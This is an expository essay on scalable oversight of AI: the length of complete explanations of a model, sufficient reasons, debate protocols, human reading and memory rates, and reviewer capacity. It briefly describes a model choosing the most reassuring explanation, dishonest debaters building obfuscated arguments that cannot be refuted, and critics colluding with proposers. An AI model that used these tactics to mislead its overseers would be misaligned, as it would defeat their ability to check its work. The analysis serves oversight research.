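The inequality holds because anyone with the explanation can build a program that prints *y*. The program uses the explanation to compute the probability of each output. It then lays the outputs end to end along a line of length 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. If *y* has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, pointing to its stretch takes about 1,000 bits. The explanation and the pointer together produce *y*, so their combined length can't be much shorter than the shortest program that prints *y*.

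Suppose an output has a description length of 10,000 bits given the input, and the model assigns it a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The pointer supplies 1,000 bits, so the explanation must supply roughly 9,000. If we ignore the constant and subtract 26 bits for the end marker, that leaves 8,974 bits, or 1,282 ASCII characters. A much worse model that assigned the same output a probability of 2⁻⁹⁰⁰⁰ could have a complete explanation of about 1,000 bits.

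An explanation of 1,282 characters is about 200 words, which anyone can read. The bound for one input can't be much greater than the length of the output, because a program can always store the output and print it. The explanation for a single input would therefore be unreadably long only if the output were too.

The bound matters more when one explanation has to cover many inputs, because it then applies to all the answers together. If a model has memorised a million people's phone numbers, each with ten random digits, a complete explanation of its answer about one person is just that person's number, which takes about 33 bits. A global explanation has to cover all the answers, which take about 33 million bits, so it needs at least 4.7 million ASCII characters.

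The constant also matters because it allows for the length of the interpreter, which Suzuki and Wang fix in advance. An interpreter for explanations in ordinary English would have to understand English, so it would probably be far longer than 9,000 bits. The worked example would then give no bound. As in teaching, an explanation can leave out whatever the reader already knows.

It is also uncertain whether real environments are complex in the required sense. Suzuki and Wang concede that nobody can realistically calculate this. They hypothesize that real environments are this complex, based on the fact that no program wrote text well enough before large language models.

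### One question, or one very long proof

Suzuki and Wang conclude that, for most applications, people should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter. They also want the people who govern AI to assume that explanations will be incomplete. Their result doesn't limit how short the answer to a single question about a model can be. For example, "Does the monitor take the author's name into account?" has a one-bit answer however large the monitor is, so the answer is easy to tell an overseer, though it may be difficult to find.

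Some legal requirements are also less demanding than complete faithfulness. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires "sufficient transparency" for high-risk systems, and an explanation can be sufficient for a user's purpose without being right about every input. Rao reads the article more strictly, suggesting that it may require the impossible because high-risk systems must be both accurate and interpretable.

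Long deductions can have short explanations for a different reason, which is that description length ignores running time. Suppose a model receives a mathematical statement and outputs its shortest proof, which is a billion lines long. "Go through all possible proofs in order of length and stop at the first one that works" is a complete explanation of the model. It is also a very short program for producing the proof from the statement, so *C*(*y* | *x*) is small and the inequality allows a very short explanation. But nobody could carry out the search to predict the proof, and knowing the search rule wouldn't help anyone follow any step of the proof.

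Suzuki and Wang list limits on running time as future work. They note that current models use the same parameters many times, so the amount of computation is even larger than the number of parameters. Leonid Levin's variant of description length accounts for time by adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. A blind search for a proof of *m* bits may have to try about 2^*m* candidates, and the logarithm of that is *m*. By Levin's measure, the search therefore adds about as much to the description length as writing out the proof would.

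### Short reasons for single decisions

Another line of research, on partial explanations, does count computation. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal whose software rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. These two features are a *sufficient reason*, a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are. This explanation is exactly right for every paper that has both features, but it doesn't cover other papers.

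A decision can have several sufficient reasons. Suppose a monitor approves changes to code if they pass the tests, and changes to documentation if they pass a spellcheck. Someone submits a code change that passes both. "It is code and it passes the tests" is a sufficient reason for approval, but so is "it passes the tests and the spellcheck", because the change would then be approved whether it was code or documentation. This example adds meanings to the three variables of a classifier from *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020).

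Both reasons are *minimal*, meaning that neither would be sufficient if any feature were removed. The usual way to find a minimal reason is to start with all the features and try dropping each in turn, keeping a feature only if the decision could change without it. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) illustrates this with a tiny neural network that has three inputs. When the inputs are 0, 1 and 1, the network scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46. If the first input varies between 0 and 1 while the others stay fixed, class 1 scores 15–22 and class 2 scores 46–55. Class 2 always scores higher, so the last two inputs are a sufficient reason. The third input alone is also sufficient.

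For a large network, even one of these checks can be very hard. Barceló and colleagues show that checking a proposed reason is coNP-complete. A counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can always rule out counterexamples quickly. Finding the *smallest* reason is harder still, because there are so many sets of features to compare.

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, compare this task with finding the smallest set of features that settles *every* decision a model makes. "Fast" here means in polynomial time, and the difficulty of the other tasks increases from NP- or coNP-complete to Σ₂ᵖ-complete:

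| Model | Smallest set for one decision | Smallest set for all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Fast |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

So for trees and networks, the local task is harder, although its answer is never longer than the global one. This is because a model has only one minimal set of features for all its decisions, and dropping features in any order leads to it, while a single decision can have a huge number of minimal reasons. For example, if a monitor requires at least 10 of 20 tests to pass and a change passes all 20, any 10 of the tests are a minimal reason, so there are 184,756 minimal reasons. The global set is all 20 tests. It shows which features can matter but not how the monitor uses them, so it is much less than a complete explanation.

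These numbers can be extremely large in practice. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) reports an image of a handwritten digit with 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons, some of them very different from each other. Whoever chooses which one to show therefore has a lot of freedom. A model optimized for approval could pick the most reassuring reason without giving a false one.

Researchers have found ways to make the search more practical. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* merges similar neurons to get a smaller network that is quicker to check. Any reason that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. It may include unnecessary features, though, so the method gradually splits the merged neurons again to remove those features. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) looks, within a time limit, for minimal reasons why a network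 classifies traffic-sign images as it does.

### Reasons that hold most of the time

An overseer might accept a reason that works in, say, 95% of cases. Such reasons can be shorter, but the shortest is still hard to find. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) studies them for decision trees, where it is fast to find a minimal exact reason (one with no feature that can be dropped) but not the smallest one. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no fast method can even roughly estimate the smallest size for every tree. To give a sense of scale, with 10,000 features, no fast method can distinguish, for every tree, a decision that 10 features settle at least 75% of the time from one that no set of fewer than 9,990 features settles even 25% of the time.

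For neural networks, allowing exceptions can make the problem harder in theory. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), Wäldchen and others were the first to study how hard it is to find probabilistic reasons, and they did so for classifiers written as logical formulas. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) extends their hardness result to a common type of neural network. For these networks, the problem is at least as hard as any in NP^PP, a class that combines searching with counting, because the explainer must calculate how often each candidate reason holds. The task is easier, though still NP-complete, if the reason only has to hold when all the other features take fixed default values.

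These results all describe the worst case, so some networks will be much easier to explain. They also concern the computation needed to find an explanation, not the effort of reading it. An overseer can read a list of ten features in seconds but may have no way to confirm that they determine the model's decision. If they don't, one input with the same values for those features and a different decision is enough to prove it.

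## How little a debate judge has to read

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that people can't answer themselves. Two models each state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards that model. The scheme depends on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

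A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. Suppose two models debate where to go on holiday, and one says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither model mentions the beaches or the weather. If the first model had a stronger objection than the passport, it should have used it, so the judge can treat this exchange as evidence about all the arguments she didn't hear.

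### Disputing a computation one half at a time

To study what debate can do in theory, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that can do only a limited amount of work, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. With one model and no opponent, this judge can decide only questions whose answers come with a proof short enough to check in full (the class NP). With two models debating, it can decide any problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes.

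A program with 1,000 bits of memory can pass through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different states before it has to stop or repeat itself, so nobody could run every such program to the end. But two models, here called the proposer and the critic, can settle what the program would output in about 1,000 rounds:

1. The proposer claims that the program ends with "yes", and states what its memory holds halfway through.
2. The critic says which half of the computation contains a mistake.
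3. The proposer states what the memory holds in the middle of that half, and the critic chooses again.
4. When a single step is left, the judge runs it herself.

If the final answer is wrong, at least one half must contain a mistake, so a critic who knows the correct states can always pursue it. If the answer is right, an honest proposer gives the correct state each time, and the last step will be correct.

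Counting works the same way. Suppose the proposer states how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion). The proposer splits the count between the lower and upper halves of the range, and the critic picks the half with the wrong count. After 40 rounds of this, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge has to do one addition per round and test that number.

Irving and colleagues also tried a small debate in which the judge, a neural network, was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly. When two programs took turns choosing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the true digit won 88.9% of the time. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the judge had ten options in the first case and two in the second, but the program arguing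 for a false digit could use whichever of the nine worked best.

### Counting the bits

A judge who follows every round still has a lot to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of it she needs to read. They define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of queries that guarantees a correct verdict, where a query is one bit that the judge reads from the debate transcript or the input. The transcript can be as long as the debaters like.

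Their main tool is *cross-examination*, in which one side writes out a whole computation and the other points out one wrong step. For example, the computation could be a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one.

1. The proposer writes down the output of every gate.
2. The critic names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads the name of that gate, then the proposer's value for it and for its two inputs.

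Suppose the critic names an AND gate, and the proposer gave its inputs as 0 and 1 and its output as 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so the proposer loses. Naming one gate out of *s* takes log₂ *s* bits and checking it takes three more, which gives

$$\mathrm{DQC}(f) \le \log_2(s) + 3$$

where *s* is the number of gates in a circuit that computes *f*. A circuit with 2⁴⁰ gates, about a trillion, therefore needs at most 43 queries. Doubling the size of the circuit adds only one.

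No protocol can do much better. A judge who makes three queries starts at one position, then reads one of two depending on what she found, then one of four. Her queries can therefore fall on at most seven possible positions, and with ℓ queries the limit is 2^ℓ − 1. If the answer can depend on any of the *n* input bits, all of them have to be among those positions, so ℓ must be more than log₂ *n*. For a million input bits, she needs at least 20 queries. Choosing queries at random doesn't help much, since a judge who accepts a one-in-three chance of error still needs at least log₂ *n* − 3.

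A debate judge needs at least around 20 queries for a million-bit input, and the upper limit depends on the problem, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that around 20 are enough however complex the problem is. For PSPACE problems, they apply cross-examination to the judge's own work. The models hold an ordinary debate, the proposer writes out the calculation that a judge of the whole transcript would do, and the critic names one wrong step in it. If that calculation takes *n*³ gates for an *n*-bit input, a million-bit input needs up to 63 queries. That is still very few, and the number grows only with the logarithm of *n* for all problems in this class.

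It may be hard to prove that any particular problem needs many more queries than the minimum. Proving that a problem in NP needs at least log₂ *n* + 6 queries would also prove that every circuit for it has at least 8*n* gates. The best such bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is about 5*n*.

### One fault in a million inputs

In the earlier example of a model with at most one fault, a teacher needed a million examples to show an overseer that there was no fault. With a critic who wins by naming a real fault, the overseer only has to read the 20 bits that identify the input the critic named and check the model on it once. If the model works properly on that input, she concludes that it has no fault.

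This leaves the judge with far less to read, but she has to rely on someone else's search, as in the agreement where silence means "no fault". The critic has a reason to report any fault, but the judge's conclusion is weaker if the critic tests only half the inputs or colludes with the proposer.

The judge also learns very little that she can use again, because she checks a claim without learning the reasoning behind it. After 43 queries she knows what the trillion-gate circuit outputs for one input, but she needs another debate for the next input. A "no fault" verdict is more useful because it covers every input to that model, but she learns nothing from it about the next version.

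### What the count leaves out

The count assumes that the judge knows the circuit. When the critic names gate 613,482, the judge has to know its type and which two gates feed it. If she had to read this from a list, the names of the two gates would take another 80 bits in a circuit with 2⁴⁰ gates, and she would have to trust the list. A computation with a regular structure avoids this problem, because a short rule determines where each step gets its inputs. Most work that people want to oversee, such as deciding whether a contract protects the tenant, has no known circuit or agreed structure of this kind.

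The judge also has to be able to check any step the critic might name. The critic chooses which one, so being able to check 99% of the steps isn't enough if the mistake is in the other 1%.

The third assumption is that the debaters have unlimited computing power. This assumption matters less for the trillion-gate circuit, which an honest debater only has to run. But in the PSPACE debate, an honest proposer may have to know what a program's memory holds after 2⁹⁹⁹ steps. Irving and colleagues present their result as an analogy and don't expect trained models to solve all of PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to conclude that a human judge could supervise models on all these problems, and argues that any study of scalable oversight should put learning at its centre.

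### Flaws that neither side can find

When debaters have limited computing power, one of them can build an argument that both know to be wrong but neither can refute. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem in *Debate update* (2020). Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who can't factor the number doesn't know which. If the debate keeps halving the range, the honest debater has to guess the right half about 1,000 times in a row.

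A judge might learn to distrust this particular argument, because its steps are obviously hard to check. Barnes and Christiano were more worried by debates about physics questions, such as how an iceberg moves. For each question they studied, they could construct a dishonest argument that they saw no way to tell from an honest one. A debater with a wrong answer picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about even odds of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then repeats the process with other subclaims. After enough repetitions, the debater has a collection of plausible false claims to build on.

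Honest arguments can be just as long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two of them, and one had about 30 statements with less than half of it expanded. The largest disagreement over any single statement was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to favour the honest side. In both the honest and the dishonest case, she sees a long argument, one debater who says it is probably sound, and another who says it has a mistake somewhere. Nearly every step she checks will be correct.

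They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can trust only the conclusions that debater can verify. This rules out the original hope that debaters could vouch for an enormous argument by exploring only small parts of it.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the proposer writes out a complete argument in steps that a person could judge, and the critic names one bad step. An honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to carry out the argument once, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If human judgements are consistent, the person has to judge at most one step, however long the argument is.

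This works only if such an argument exists and is short enough to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why it may be too long. A model may have learned shortcuts from its training data that solve a problem in a few steps, while an argument that people could judge might be as long as the training data. The natural remedy is to expand only the disputed step. If the model's argument has a million steps and each takes a million steps to spell out for a person, the proposer writes two million steps instead of a trillion. But this brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments, because the critic may know that one of the model's steps is wrong without knowing which one to expand.

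Human judgements also vary, so the protocol needs a second condition. Suppose a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because of a flaw in the study's method. The proposer must predict what share of people would agree that the flaw is there, say three quarters. If the critic objects, enough people judge the study to test that prediction. Small errors in such predictions could add up over a long argument, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that if no judgement's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by less than some limit of *K* points.

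The number of human judgements then grows with *K*² but not with the length of the argument. Even with *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, because the judge has to estimate a probability to within 1/600. The computer-checked proof uses different constants, and a practical protocol would presumably need only a much rougher estimate. If every step of a long argument matters, *K* can be as large as the number of steps, so the number of judgements can still grow with the argument's length.

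### Putting probabilities on the parts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol in which nobody has to write out the whole argument or find the flaw in it. The prover divides a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim further. At the end, a person judges a claim directly. The prover gains if the estimate was off in the direction the prover said, and loses if it was off in the other direction.

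Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither model knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says that the estimate is too low, it is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1 each time, but it loses 0.9 the other time. On average it gains nothing, so obfuscation gives the prover no advantage.

This makes an honest prover's task harder, because an estimator can cast doubt on a good argument by giving many of its parts slightly low probabilities. The protocol therefore requires the honest argument to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

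For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are. If a conclusion instead needs all ten of its subclaims, a 10% chance of error in each can be enough to make it certainly false, so ρ = 10. A long mathematical proof is fragile in this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check such proofs and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

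If the honest prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct. An honest estimator can still beat a false argument, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The guarantee is an average over questions, so a judge can't be sure of every verdict. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. Its procedure for constructing one requires the true answers, which nobody could compute in a reasonable time, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

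This theory is still changing. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a newer protocol and proves that it is "instance optimal". This roughly means that no other protocol does much better on any given problem without further assumptions about how human judgements are structured.

### When the judge doesn't know the words

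All of these protocols end with a step that the judge can check, in the best case without special knowledge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate about a large pull request that narrows to one function, then to a library it uses, and finally to which version of that library is installed. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

Irving and colleagues imagine a harder case, a proof thousands of pages long in a field of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The critic claims that the first mistake is on page 1,729. After some debate, the two models agree on three statements about "free functors" and "left adjoints" and disagree only on whether a fourth follows from them. A judge who has never heard these terms may still see from the form of the statements that it does. But if the models disagree about whether left adjoints are unique, she can't tell who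 is right from the form of the sentence. The models then have to go back to the definitions and keep debating until they disagree only about the logic.

Outside mathematics, there may be no definitions to go back to. For example, whether a change fits the design of a project depends on what experienced maintainers mean by a good fit. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts' concepts let them make much shorter arguments than they could make to a layperson. Experts may also trust a concept because it has worked in many cases they have seen, not because of an argument from simpler principles. A debater can't pass on that experience in one sentence. Either the debater argues without the concept, which can make the argument enormously longer, or the judge needs enough examples to learn it.

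### How many rounds a reviewer can manage

A judge who can check every step will still make mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person who questions a single AI model instead of watching two debate. She accepts the model's claim if it passes a series of checks, and rejects it as soon as one fails. More checks make her less likely to accept a false claim, but each is another chance to reject a true one by mistake. If she does each check correctly 98% of the time, she has about an 80% chance of getting through 11 without a mistake. At 90%, she can do only two before that chance falls below 80%.

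In their model, the chance *c* of doing a check correctly is at least

$$c = f(e, \xi)\, e^{-\ell / r(\xi)}$$

- The *e* inside *f* is the effort she spends on the check, while the other *e* is the usual mathematical constant.
- ξ is her expertise, including the tools she has.
- ℓ is the cognitive load, which is how much she has to read and keep in mind.
- *f* and *r* increase with expertise, or at least don't fall, and so does *f* with effort.

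When the judge's total effort is fixed, each extra round leaves less effort for the others. Zhang and colleagues work through an example in which the judge may accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones. Two rounds are always enough to meet the first limit. The second limit allows at most four rounds with 20 units of effort and at most ten with 180, so nine times the effort allows only two and a half times as many rounds. The units are arbitrary and the model hasn't been fitted to any data from people, so the pattern matters more than the numbers.

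Dividing the work into smaller checks can still help. In another of their examples, a person checks a claimed product of two matrices. If she multiplies the matrices herself, the bound on her chance of accepting a wrong answer is 6.2%, above the 5% limit. Five small random checks, with the same total effort, lower the bound to 3.3%. The advantage depends on how hard the full multiplication is for her. If its load were half as large, doing the full multiplication would also meet the limit.

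A debate judge faces a similar problem if she has to follow every round. In the debate about primes, she does 40 additions, and if she gets each one right 98% of the time, she gets all 40 right only 45% of the time. With cross-examination, she only has to judge one disputed step. But if that step contains unfamiliar terms, she is less likely to judge it correctly in this model, because its load is high and her expertise is low. Teaching her the terms would make this check and later ones more reliable, but would leave her less time for checking. The model can't show how best to divide her time between the two, because it treats her expertise as fixed throughout the review.

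## How fast people read, remember and review

The units of effort in Zhang and colleagues' model are arbitrary, but researchers have measured how fast people type, read, listen and memorise, and have converted many of the results into bits per second. These figures give a rough range for *r*, the rate at which an overseer can take in an explanation.

### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews measurements from most of the past century and concludes that human throughput is about 10 bits per second. In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister describes throughput as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second. Only differences that matter for the task count. A typist's choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard they press the key doesn't.

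The first example is an expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, compared with five or six bits if all the dozens of keys on a keyboard were equally likely. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random characters.

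The second example involves much less movement. At a competition in 2023, Tommy Cherry studied a scrambled Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds, put on a blindfold, and solved it in just over seven more. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so Cherry took in 65 bits while he was looking:

$$\frac{65\ \text{bits}}{5.5\ \text{s}} \approx 11.8\ \text{bits per second}$$

The rate is about the same when the hands have little to do, which is evidence against the objection that the typist's fingers limit the rate.

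Memorising a shuffled pack of cards is a little faster. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and the 2018 record holder studied one for 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second. The contestant had to remember the order until recall began, five minutes after first seeing the cards.

Other activities in the review range from about 5 bits per second, for memorising binary digits, to 30–50 for recognising an object in half a second. Zheng and Meister say that many of their estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of two. Several are based on champions' performances. The New York Times (2024) reports that 168,000 volunteers in a typing study averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second by the same calculation.

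The number of bits in a piece of language also depends on how well the receiver can predict it. *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (Kamper, 2026) used language models to measure how unpredictable audiobooks are. The recordings used for training average about 163 words a minute, close to the narration speed for which Zheng and Meister calculate 13 bits per second. Yet Kamper got 25 bits per second with a three-billion-parameter model, and 27.5 with a much smaller model that predicts text less well. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) measured ordinary conversation in a similar way and found 13 bits per second. An often-quoted figure of 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages comes from a method that predicts each syllable only from the one before.

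So a safer estimate is tens of bits per second at most, rather than exactly 10. The difference doesn't matter much for an overseer with a million words to read.

### What the figure leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times that the estimate omits the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would make it far higher. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that he and a colleague, Pruszynski, made the same objection in a published comment. But Sauerbrei accepts the estimate for conscious tasks and calls the argument for it "pretty airtight". Studying an explanation is a conscious task, so his objection doesn't imply that an overseer has any extra capacity for it.

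A second limitation, which matters more here, is that the rate counts a person's choices but not their effects, as Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* A few words can bring to mind a lot of knowledge that the speaker and listener already share. If a colleague writes "same bug as last week", the message carries few bits, but a reviewer who remembers that bug now knows where to look, what went wrong and probably how to fix it.

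The rate therefore doesn't measure understanding. The record holder recited 1,467 binary digits from memory and didn't need to know what any of them meant. A single sentence can also change how someone sees a problem she has worked on for years.

Pictures might also help, though probably less than *Leverage Laws* (2026) suggests. It argues that a good dashboard or diagram conveys "orders of magnitude" more bits per second than a prose summary, while conceding that human visual capacity is poorly characterised. The eye takes in far more than 10 bits per second, but even object recognition, the fastest activity in Zheng and Meister's review, reaches only three to five times that rate. A diagram can still save an overseer a lot of time by showing her which part to examine.

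### A million tokens

Zheng and Meister estimate that people read at 28–45 bits per second. They count each letter as one bit, and the eyes take in seven to nine letters during each pause of 200–250 milliseconds. Measured reading speeds imply a lower figure. Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. At five characters a word and one bit per character, the average is about 20 bits per second.

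Textbooks used to give 300 words a minute as the typical reading speed, a figure Brysbaert attributes partly to the use of short, easy texts. In one series of experiments, students had 1.75 minutes to read as many 30-word paragraphs as they could, marking a word in each that didn't fit. The paragraphs were at primary-school level, and the students read about 309 words a minute. On two similar tests with harder paragraphs, students read 212 and 130–154 words a minute. A model's chain of thought about an unfamiliar problem is presumably closer in difficulty to the harder paragraphs.

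A chain of thought of a million tokens (the words and pieces of words that language models work with) is about 750,000 words long. Reading it once at 238 words a minute takes about 52 hours, and an overseer with 15 minutes could read less than half a percent of it. Most adults would need between 42 and 71 hours to read it all, and at the speeds on the hardest test it would take 81–96 hours. Speed reading wouldn't solve this, because people can't read more than 1,000 words a minute without severe loss of understanding.

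She would also forget most of it. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much people retain, using experiments in which they read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and were tested later. After allowing for correct guesses, he found that people retain about two bits per second of study, and that an adult remembers roughly a billion bits in total. In *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, Ralph Merkle prefers this approach to counting the brain's synapses, because nobody knows how many of them contribute to memory.

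At that rate, the overseer remembers about 380,000 bits from 52 hours of reading. The text contains around 3.75 million bits, at five bits a word, so she remembers about a tenth of it. Both numbers are rough, and what she remembers may not include the step where the model went wrong.

### Seven billion parameters

A model's weights describe its behaviour completely, but they are far longer than any chain of thought. A model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per parameter. A person taking in 10 bits per second would need 5.6 billion seconds to read them all, or about 177 years without sleep. Those 56 billion bits are 56 times Landauer's estimate of everything an adult remembers.

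Suzuki and Wang make a similar comparison and get a shorter time. They calculate that someone who reads 238 words a minute, day and night, gets through about 4 billion bits a year, so the model would take 14 years to read. The times differ because Suzuki and Wang assume seven bits per character, the space needed to store it, while Zheng and Meister count only the one bit or so that a reader couldn't have predicted. Weights aren't as predictable as English, so nobody could read them at that pace and take them in. Suzuki and Wang also cite the record for memorising the digits of pi, which is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits.

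A complete explanation could still be much shorter than the weights (see "How short a complete explanation of a model can be").

### How experts do better

To follow an argument, a reader has to keep several parts in mind at once. In 1956 George Miller reviewed experiments, including tests of how long a list people could repeat after hearing it once. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) cites his answer of seven items, plus or minus two. Later researchers have put the limit closer to four.

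An item can hold a lot of information, however. Someone who can keep seven items in mind remembers seven binary digits if each digit is an item. If she has practised hearing every three digits as one number, such as "101" as "five", she remembers 21. Psychologists call a group remembered as one item a *chunk*.

In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon let chess players look at a position for five seconds and then asked them to rebuild it. A master could place about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage disappeared. The master had learned thousands of common patterns and could remember several pieces as one chunk, but didn't have a better memory in general.

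In the terms used earlier, prior knowledge mostly reduces *I*, the number of bits an explanation has to convey, and leaves *r* about the same. Mathematics depends heavily on this. Xie and Alanwar describe an analysis of Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, in which definitions build on other definitions. The length of a fully written-out definition grows exponentially with the number of layers, while the version mathematicians write stays about the same length. Someone who doesn't know the terms, like the debate judge who has never heard of free functors, may have to work through all the layers instead of reading one line.

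Experts develop this speed through years of study, and it helps only when the model's work follows patterns they know. If a model has found its own method, an expert may lose most of the advantage, as chess masters do when shown a random board. Familiar patterns can also mislead. The line in Bun looked nearly the same in Zig and Rust, so a reviewer who recognised it would have had little reason to read it twice.

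### More work than reviewers

An institution has many things to review and a fixed number of people to do it. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition for proper review as

$$V \times L \le C$$

where *V* is the number of outputs that need review in some period, *L* is the reviewer time that one output needs, and *C* is the reviewer time available. Naito calls this an uncalibrated hypothesis. As arithmetic it is hard to dispute, but *L* is difficult to pin down, because reviewers under pressure can always spend less time on each item and still call it a review.

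If a proper review takes an hour, the 12 pull requests that one account sent to Lamb's project would take 12 hours. A maintainer with three hours can review three of them properly, or skim them all.

An institution may not notice that its reviewers are missing more errors. Suppose reviewers get 100 outputs a month, 5% contain an error, and they catch 80% of the errors. They catch four and miss one. Now volume triples, the reviewers have no more time, and they catch only 40%. Of 15 errors, they catch six and miss nine. Missed errors have risen from one to nine, but the institution only knows that caught errors have risen from four to six.

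Naito also proves that if the total load grows by a constant percentage each year and capacity grows by a constant amount, load eventually exceeds capacity. With load growing at 30% a year and capacity otherwise fixed, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by only 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by only 11.4 years. This result depends on growth that no real institution could sustain forever, and it fails if tools raise capacity as fast as the load grows, as AI reviewers might. Naito replies that someone has to check the AI reviewers, and that a person who approves work just because an AI reviewer approved it hasn't reviewed anything. The argument also excludes work that a mechanical check can settle, so it applies less to a program with a good test suite than to a legal brief.

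Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

### Patent examiners with less time

Patent offices also provide some of the best evidence on what happens when reviewers have less time. US examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application. Each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts the time they are allowed per application by 10–15%, and examiners at the top grade get about half as long as those at the bottom. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners through these promotions, so they could compare each examiner with themselves at an earlier grade.

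After promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. Naito, who cites the study in support of the constraint, adds that they also searched less for earlier inventions. The additional patents were of below-average quality, which is hard to explain if the examiners had only become quicker at recognising good applications as they gained experience.

The mistakes that rushed reviewers make probably depend on the rules for approval. US law presumes that a patent application meets the requirements, so an examiner has to find a reason to reject it, and one who runs out of time grants the patent. If an organisation approves an AI agent's work unless someone objects, a shortage of time should likewise lead it to approve work it should have rejected. If it rejects anything that nobody has reviewed, the shortage would cause a backlog instead.

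### Reviewing AI-written code

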